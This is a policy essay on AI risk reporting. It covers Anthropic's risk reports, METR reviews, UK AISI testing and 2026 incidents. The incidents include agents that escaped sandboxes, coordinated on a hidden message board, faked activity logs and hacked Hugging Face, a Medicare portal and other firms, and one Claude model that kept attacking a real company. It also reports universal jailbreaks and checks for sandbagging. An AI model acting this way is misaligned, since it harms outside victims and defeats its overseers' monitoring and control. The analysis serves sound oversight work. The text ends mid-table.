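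A risk rating can stay the same while the evidence behind it gets weaker. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's comparison of Anthropic's February and August reports, the company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in August. Its best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models. Even before the February report, Anthropic had written that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

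Readers can't be sure that the rating stayed the same. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the February conclusion as "very low". Anthropic may have changed the wording after METR's review, or the blogger may have simplified it. A fixed table of ratings in every report, with the date of each change, would prevent this confusion.

After Anthropic learned about the missing filters, it retroactively raised its February risk rating for the non-novel weapons category, though the blogger notes that the new rating was still no higher than "low". A yearly government report that had already used the February rating would have needed a correction.

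### Who gets to see the rest

Anthropic gives four main reasons for removing passages from its public risk reports: legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and people's privacy. It promises to mark each cut and briefly explain it. At least 200 employees see the full text, so many people could notice a misleading cut, although all of them work for the company.

Removing text for public safety is easy to accept when the passage would help someone make a weapon, but removing it for commercial secrecy is harder to judge. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed business information where no "commensurate public benefit" justified publishing it. Anthropic therefore had to weigh its own interests against the public's, but it showed METR the removed text and asked whether the cuts were appropriate.

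Outside reviewers have changed what Anthropic publishes. METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March 2026 versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one (METR, 2026). METR was more critical of the section on automated research in the February Risk Report, writing that it didn't think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". It then reviewed a second version and again expected changes to the public text (METR, 2026).

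The review of the August misalignment section was much more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the researchers say they didn't change their conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

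That distinction is useful for a regulator because a company can reach the right conclusion about its risk through a bad argument, and the same argument might lead to the wrong conclusion next year, with a more dangerous model.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can also request a review, but Zvi noted that it hadn't done so for the August report.

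Anthropic may already have reached that high bar. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. METR later spent months investigating the second possibility, using internal test scores, data on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. According to its findings, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

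Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The confidence interval makes this uncertain, and a doubling on one index is not enough under the policy. The policy also compares the new rate with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and therefore whether it must submit to a full outside review.

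The public can't check METR's reasoning very far either. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made cuts, and that its conclusions depended on the missing material. Greater access therefore made METR's conclusions better informed but harder for outsiders to verify. A regulator with a right to the full text could check much more of the reasoning.

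The terms for reviewers may improve. Anthropic's policy would bar reviewers in a required review from disclosing confidential information but wouldn't otherwise restrict what they publish. Jurkovic and colleagues also expect future terms to differ, because they agreed to their review before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators.

### Why a reader can't rank the companies

OpenAI instead published a safety report with each major launch, according to David Robinson, who led the writing of these reports until he resigned in 2026. Mowshowitz quotes his resignation essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thinks AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that new rules won't be sufficient unless the companies' culture also changes. He doesn't say in the quoted passage that OpenAI's reports were false, but it isn't reassuring that the person in charge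 of them came to this view.

The companies' biological thresholds all concern the help a model gives to people with limited training or resources, but they define that help differently. Anthropic asks whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Under OpenAI's April 2025 rules, a model reached the "High" level if it gave novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold depended on whether a model's help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale.

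Suppose all three companies ran the same test, in which biology graduates planned the production of a known virus and experts marked the plans out of 100. Graduates who used a model averaged 60, and those with only a search engine averaged 40. Anthropic would have to decide whether 20 extra marks is "significant" help. OpenAI would have to ask how the search-engine group would have done with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind would also need to estimate how many people might attempt an attack and how many they might kill. The companies could therefore reach three different conclusions even if they agreed about the test.

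The companies also choose their own tests. If one company has graduates write a plan and another has its model answer questions about laboratory work, a higher score on the second test doesn't show that the second company's model would be more useful to a murderer.

The companies' ratings are also hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, so the same model could be "High" on OpenAI's scale and "low" on Anthropic's. A journalist who listed the two ratings side by side would make OpenAI look far more dangerous than Anthropic without evidence that it is.

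Anthropic's own reports are also hard to compare over time. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons. According to iXBT, the old threshold covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new one covers only models that functionally replace scarce human experts. A model could meet the old threshold but not the new one, so a reader who saw only "threshold not crossed" in two successive reports might miss a real increase in danger. Anthropic says the new wording describes the threat better, which may be true, and it listed the change in the August report. It could also have published the result under the old threshold for one more report.

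The policy acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

METR has tried a comparison across companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and the risk that those agents were misaligned. All four took part voluntarily, and METR assessed them over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This report is much closer to what a government office would need than separate company reports are, but it was a pilot on one kind of risk, and it doesn't show which of the four has the best protection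 against biological weapons.

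## Public assessments based on governments' and scientists' own evidence

METR could compare four companies' internal agents only because all four agreed to take part. A government that can't demand filings can still publish regular accounts of AI risk, either by having scientists review the published research or by testing models itself. Britain has backed both approaches. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, came out in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own tests in December 2025, in its first Frontier AI Trends Report.

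### A review of published research

The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asked for a shared account of the science. The British government commissioned the resulting International AI Safety Report, and AISI provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a team of more than 30 writers.

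Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outside specialists comment on the early drafts, and that a combined draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and an advisory panel. On the chair's website, Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries with a nominee on the panel, plus the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The 29 include China but not the United States, which produced nearly two-thirds of the notable models of 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the text, but the writers had full discretion over it. No company could remove a passage, whereas Anthropic could remove passages from METR's review of its August risk report.

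The report makes no policy recommendations. Its second edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable models, and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the first edition covered. It uses evidence published before December 2025 and identifies where that evidence is limited. It has solid data on AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future abilities.

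The evidence on AI and cyberattacks is mixed, and the writers leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks.

The assessment reports disagreement among experts in much the same way as the European Board's summaries. It presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the ones that AI replaces, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly. The assessment's summary doesn't give the number of economists on each side, so "some" is about as informative as the Board's "some providers". But the chapters contain more than 1,000 numbered references, so readers can look up who holds which view, which they usually can't do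 with the Board's summaries.

The bigger limitation is that the writers lack access to developers' internal information and systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers leave much undisclosed about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Independent researchers can't build equivalents, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

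According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the writers also admit that data on how common and how severe the harms are remains limited for the vast majority of risks. A review like this ages quickly, too. Within two months of its publication, Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally, a model the writers could not have learned about from the research literature.

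### Testing the models directly

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For two years it shared its results mainly with other officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the time it published those results, it had tested more than 30 models.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute tests companies' AI models. Companies give it access to versions of their models through an API, the kind of connection software developers use. Sometimes the institute gets a model before its public release, or a version with different safeguards. It tests models' skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, their ability to work without supervision, and abilities they would need to evade human control, such as copying themselves to other computers.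 It also tests companies' safeguards and studies effects on users, including persuasion and emotional dependence. Staff normally repeat each task ten times per model, because a model can succeed once by luck.

Some of the experiments involve people. In one, non-experts wrote instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure in virology. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, slightly more than half of the other group would have. The hypothetical cyber test uses the same kind of comparison.

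In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone early in a security career. Two years later, the best models completed half. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert-level tasks, which normally require at least ten years of experience.

The results on safeguards are the hardest to find elsewhere. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system they tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak, and AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

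#### Results without names

The Trends Report doesn't say which company made the ten-minute model. The institute says it doesn't label models or developers because it wants to show trends rather than rank anyone. Many of its charts plot the best score any model had reached by each date, so weaker models don't appear in them.

Leaving out the systems' names is a tolerable loss when the subject is dangerous abilities, since the threat comes from the strongest model an attacker can get, but it is a serious loss when the subject is safeguards. AISI writes that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent systems, and a hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which ones. Customers can't avoid a careless company that they can't identify, so the company has less reason to improve.

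AISI has since named models in some of its results, including results from its hardest cyber test, so anonymity can't be a strict condition of access. Companies may object less to a finding that their model is good at hacking than to a finding that its safeguards fail in ten minutes.

#### Where the measures stand now

The cyber figures in the Trends Report are badly out of date. In December 2025, AISI wrote that models still struggled in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long series of steps. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended range. It then built harder ranges. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, "Zero Energy", which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research.

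Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with an American security company and chose not to plant a route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for a faster run. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

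The result is limited because the models ran without their usual safeguards and faced no human defenders. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes a deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because more computing power or a human helper could improve the results.

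In an updated comparison on its home page, the AI Security Institute also reports that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long defenders have before a new ability is available without any company's safeguards.

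These updates came as separate posts. AISI had said it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but gave no date for the next one. In October 2026 its home page still linked to the first edition. A reader who wants an overview of the year has to assemble it from blog posts, and can't easily tell which of the older measures AISI has stopped using.

### What only the developer knows

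The two British-backed reports cover what a model can do much better than what a company does with it.

| Question | Published research | AISI's tests | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a released model do? | Usually, after a delay | Yes | Yes |
| What can an unreleased model do? | Only what the company publishes | Only if the company gives access | Yes |
| How does the company use its models internally? | Only what the company publishes | No | Yes |
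| Did the safeguards run for every user? | No | No | Yes, if it checks |

Anthropic's missing filters show why the last row matters. In the Trends Report, AISI gave Anthropic's classifiers as an example of the new defences behind the progress against biological misuse. At the time, Anthropic's biological filters had been off for months on the platforms its contractors used. AISI wasn't wrong about the classifiers, but it tested the versions that companies gave it, and no number of jailbreak attempts on those would have revealed a faulty setting on a different platform.

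A mandatory filing wouldn't have revealed the fault either, since Anthropic didn't know about it. But only Anthropic could have found it, and a duty to report on everywhere people use its models might have made the company look sooner.

Internal use is becoming a larger part of the risk. In its October 2026 post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems. Tests shortly before release come too late for those risks. AISI wants to help the industry agree on better practices and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

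### Whether testing beats self-reporting

Supporters of direct testing can point to three advantages over company filings. AISI gives different companies' models the same tasks, which avoids the problem of developers each measuring cyber risk differently. It wrote its biology and chemistry questions privately, which makes them harder for developers to train on. It also has no sales to lose if a model does badly. Much other safety testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The Federal Reserve's stress tests follow similar reasoning, but the Fed can require banks to hand over their data.

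*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that changing this would take legislation. In September 2026, Anthropic didn't give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

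Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. AISI could presumably have used these models as an ordinary customer, but it would have lost early access and any version without safeguards, which is the version that shows what a model can do.

AISI regained access after 17 days. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute still got some of the most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra. So the interruption did limited damage, but it was caused by a foreign government, not a reluctant company. A British law compelling access might not have prevented it, because the companies would then have faced conflicting demands from the British and US governments.

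The other objection is that a test finds only what its designers look for. Zero Energy measured whether a model could break into a network on its own. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test doesn't show whether seven in ten novices could break into the network with a model's help. The designers can also make mistakes. A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to require.

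Tests can miss abilities that a model has. AISI usually can't fine-tune the models it examines and doesn't give them as much computing power as it could. When its staff spent two weeks improving the software around one model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and a developer or a well-funded attacker could spend much longer.

A model might also hide its abilities. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for reasoning about deliberate underperformance. It found none, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. This is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025, but the monitor could catch only a model that wrote down what it was doing, and AISI accepts that some may have underperformed without being detected.

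AISI's results are better evidence about abilities and safeguards than a company's own account, and if a public risk report can use only one of them, it should use AISI's. But AISI can't ask for access to a model it doesn't know exists. If developers had to tell AISI which models they use internally and what those models are allowed to do, it could at least choose what to test next.

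## How the incidents of 2026 would have been reported

In 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools), some of the agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the best-known break-in, so a body like AISI might never have known to ask for it. Nobody died or was injured in the three cases below. Enough dates are public to work out what each reporting law would have achieved.

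### Three break-ins

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, in test environments it had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on very hard tasks got online, left each other messages on an improvised board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement before announcing it on 16 July, when it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

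Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

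In the last case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its access to some information. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, called the impact "relatively minor".

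| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From 11 July | From April | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Developer discovers it | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Developer tells the victim | By 21 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 10 September |
| The public learns of it | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July | 24 September |

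The discovery date for the Hugging Face incident is generous to OpenAI, because in late May one of its teams had already seen an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. It closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the people leading that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

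The Medicare delay had more than one cause. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI took four weeks to send a notice after recording the breach internally. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed the notice to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Government cybersecurity staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. The government's own systems had missed the break-in.

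### What each law would have required

Suppose the laws of California, New York and Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act had all been in force. Under the state laws, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, so none of the three cases qualifies on that ground. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold".

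That answer is open to challenge, because the states also count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Mission Local, drawing on METR's investigation, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also says the law didn't apply because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

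OpenAI could reply that the deception didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the definition also requires. That argument would be awkward for a company that has called the attack a "warning shot" and written that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

The other two cases are clearer under state law. Anthropic's models weren't trying to deceive Anthropic, and the Medicare agent got around Australia's controls, not OpenAI's.

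The FRONTIER Act would count a loss of control even without an injury. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, and the Medicare break-in probably would. Whether the Anthropic cases qualify depends on whether a developer has lost control of a model that is carrying out its instructions against the wrong target. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is a fair description of the case involving the internal research model, which stopped when it concluded that its target was real. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and kept attacking. A regulator could reasonably count one of Anthropic's three incidents, or all of them.

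The table gives the state deadlines that would have applied if each case had counted, starting from the discovery dates above.

| | Counts under the state laws? | Counts under the FRONTIER Act? | California's deadline | New York's and Illinois's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable, as deception | Almost certainly | 4 August | 23 July |
| Three organisations | No | Depends on the meaning of "control" | 8 August | 27 July |
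| Medicare portal | No | Probably | 27 August | 15 August |

The Hugging Face deadlines would have come much earlier if an earlier event had counted as "discovery". New York doesn't let a developer wait until its investigation is finished, so its 72 hours might have started on 5 July. OpenAI would then have owed a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in. If the late-May sighting had counted as discovery, even California's longer deadline would have passed by the middle of June. An agency that received a "short and plain statement" about agents leaving each other notes might have understood it no better than OpenAI's managers did, but it could have asked whether the tests were still running.

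These reports wouldn't necessarily have helped Australia either. Developers file them with a state agency. California's agency may share them with other American officials, but the act doesn't mention the victim or a foreign government. So OpenAI could have filed on time in August, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, could still have found out in September. Laws that make hacked companies disclose data breaches don't solve this, because a victim can't disclose a breach it hasn't noticed, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed theirs.

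#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced a narrower federal bill that deals only with incidents. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers would have seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it, and could add details later. For the gravest cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself without human help, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper, printed Moran's announcement, which lists what developers would report:

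- attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats

This list covers abilities as well as events, and it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. Agents that faked their logs and talked through a hidden message board were arguably evading oversight, so OpenAI would have had to report by 27 July, or in early June if the late-May sighting counted. The other cases fit less well, because Claude wasn't evading anyone's oversight and an old statistics portal is a weak example of critical infrastructure. The announcement mentions notices to Congress but no report to the public.

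### What a yearly report would have added

If the Office of Emergency Services keeps its reading of the law, California's first yearly report, due on 1 January 2027, needn't mention any of these cases. If all of them had counted under the law, an anonymised version might say, "During testing, AI models gained unauthorised access to the systems of at least five outside organisations." The public would read this more than five months after OpenAI admitted its role, and would learn nothing new from it.

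New York's and Illinois's broader reports could describe all three cases and compare the companies' responses, even if none of the cases was legally an incident. The FRONTIER Act's report would probably include the Hugging Face attack, but the public might never see that report.

A yearly report would have been much more valuable if the companies had kept quiet, because even one anonymous sentence would then have been news. But it would have come too late to have the effect of OpenAI's announcement in July, which led Anthropic to begin a review two days later. By the next day, Anthropic had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a similar review of its own past tests, which it started after the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic had first read about escaping agents in a yearly report in January, its three victims might have gone another five months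 without knowing that anyone had been in their systems.

This is the best evidence in the episode for publishing incidents quickly and by name. A vague notice that "a developer" had "a containment problem" would have given Anthropic less reason to search and less idea of what to search for.

### Whether a risk report could have warned anyone

The general danger was already public. According to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from a sealed-off system in April after a researcher dared it to get out and send a message, and then found its own way to the wider internet. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure around them.

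A careful reader in May could have known that a capable model might escape if asked to. The Mythos result couldn't show that OpenAI's agents would soon start getting online without being asked, or that the company wasn't watching for it. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the hacking tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

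A developer risk report on internal use, filed at the end of June, could have disclosed that OpenAI tested its models most capable of hacking with the monitors off. An official could have objected to that without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. The same report could have mentioned the unauthorised internet access in late May, if the team that saw it had told the people writing the report. But the state laws require only a summary of whatever assessments the developer has made, so OpenAI could have left out both facts without breaking those laws.

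A risk report might also have given useful figures on how the developer's models behaved in training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, it found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment had become more common as training went on, and that training had rewarded this behaviour. Figures showing such an increase are a much better warning than a statement that the overall risk remains low. But OpenAI found the increase only after the attack, so a duty to report such figures would help only if it made companies measure them beforehand.

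Anthropic's case is less encouraging. A report written in June would probably have described its test environments as sealed, because Anthropic believed they were. It had made the same sort of honest mistake in February about its contractors' missing biological filters. The useful question for both companies is how they checked. Anthropic now accepts that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the fault sooner, and a form requiring the date and result of the last such test would have exposed the omission.

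### What makes people report near misses

In late May, OpenAI's agents had escaped their environments but hadn't yet broken into Hugging Face. Safety specialists would call this a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. No law would have required OpenAI to report it unless officials read the definitions very broadly.

Other industries collect near misses because they are far more common than accidents, and an agency that waits for deaths misses most of the available lessons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail, dams and healthcare. It cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 per cent caused major harm.

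The most admired system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1975. NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The industry also helped design the system, which made people more willing to trust it.

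American railways copied this model, but the attempt largely failed. NASA also runs their reporting system, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator aren't enough if companies see no benefit in joining.

Wei and Heim suspect that AI could turn out like rail. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and they have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. There are also so few companies that one or two refusals would leave a voluntary system with very little to collect.

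Fear of liability is another obstacle to reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, so even a compulsory report may have little evidence to support it. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Australia's task force is considering whether the Medicare break-in was a crime. Both inquiries seem justified, but they may make other companies more reluctant to report incidents.

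For these reasons, the study suggests that learning from mistakes and punishing them may need separate systems. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues had already proposed a system for learning from mistakes in *Message Incoming* (2024). They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but doesn't police companies, to run a voluntary and confidential hub for AI incidents and hazards. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports would get access to everyone else's. The paper puts the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year, which is trivial compared with what developers spend.

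The Hugging Face attack suggests that developers should be protected when they report near misses, but not when an outsider has been harmed. OpenAI could have received protection for promptly reporting what its team saw in May, when no outsider had suffered, but that protection shouldn't have covered the July break-in, which had a victim. Given the experience on the railways, near-miss reports from the largest developers should probably be compulsory as well as protected. Wei and Heim note that most existing near-miss systems are voluntary, but they don't rule out a compulsory one.

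Clear definitions matter too. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" gives an AI developer at least as much room to argue.

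Somebody also has to find out why a near miss happened. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack at OpenAI's request, within limits that OpenAI set. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the investigation covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says the period began on 26 June. Neither period includes May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response had been. OpenAI is therefore the only source on why the warning in May didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the airline and the regulator, would investigate that kind of question.

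### Rules that governments are now considering

OpenAI has asked California to widen the law to cover models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the proposed trigger as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. All three break-ins would probably meet that test, but the May near miss probably wouldn't because, as far as anyone has disclosed, the agents got past only OpenAI's own controls.

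On 18 September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting, but the Legislature would have to turn them into law.

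Australia is also planning a law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that the government would create a regulator and make AI companies report hacks. The review behind this plan only asks officials to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review creates no duty and sets no start date.

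### Fast reports and yearly reports

Incident reports should provide the information that can't wait. Victims need to know that someone has been in their systems, and other developers need to know what to look for in their own. Both need a name and a rough description within days, even if parts of it later turn out to be wrong. Wei and Heim suggest a short first report soon after discovery, followed by the results of the investigation. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in August and finished checking the facts afterwards. The warning should also go directly to the victim, which the state laws don't require.

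A yearly report is better for questions that readers can't answer from a single incident. Anthropic's break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate means little until readers can compare it with the following year's rate, or with the rate at another company that searched just as thoroughly. The yearly report could also cover how many developers monitor their hacking tests, how many near misses they recorded, and whether the previous year's fixes worked.

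The most revealing figure might be how long a developer takes to notice what its models have done. In 2026 that was nine days for the Hugging Face incident, up to eight weeks for the Medicare incident and about three months for the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins. An agency could publish the typical delay every year without naming anyone, and a falling number would be good evidence that companies were watching their models more closely. To calculate the delay, the agency needs to know when each incident happened and when the developer discovered it, but California's law requires only the date of the incident.

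## How filings can be compared, checked and combined

An agency can publish a typical industry-wide figure, such as how long developers take to notice a break-in, only if every developer files the same facts in the same form. Existing AI laws, bills and voluntary practices differ on who files, what they file, who checks it and what the public sees.

| | Who files | What the filing contains | Who checks it | What the public sees |
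|---|---|---|---|---|
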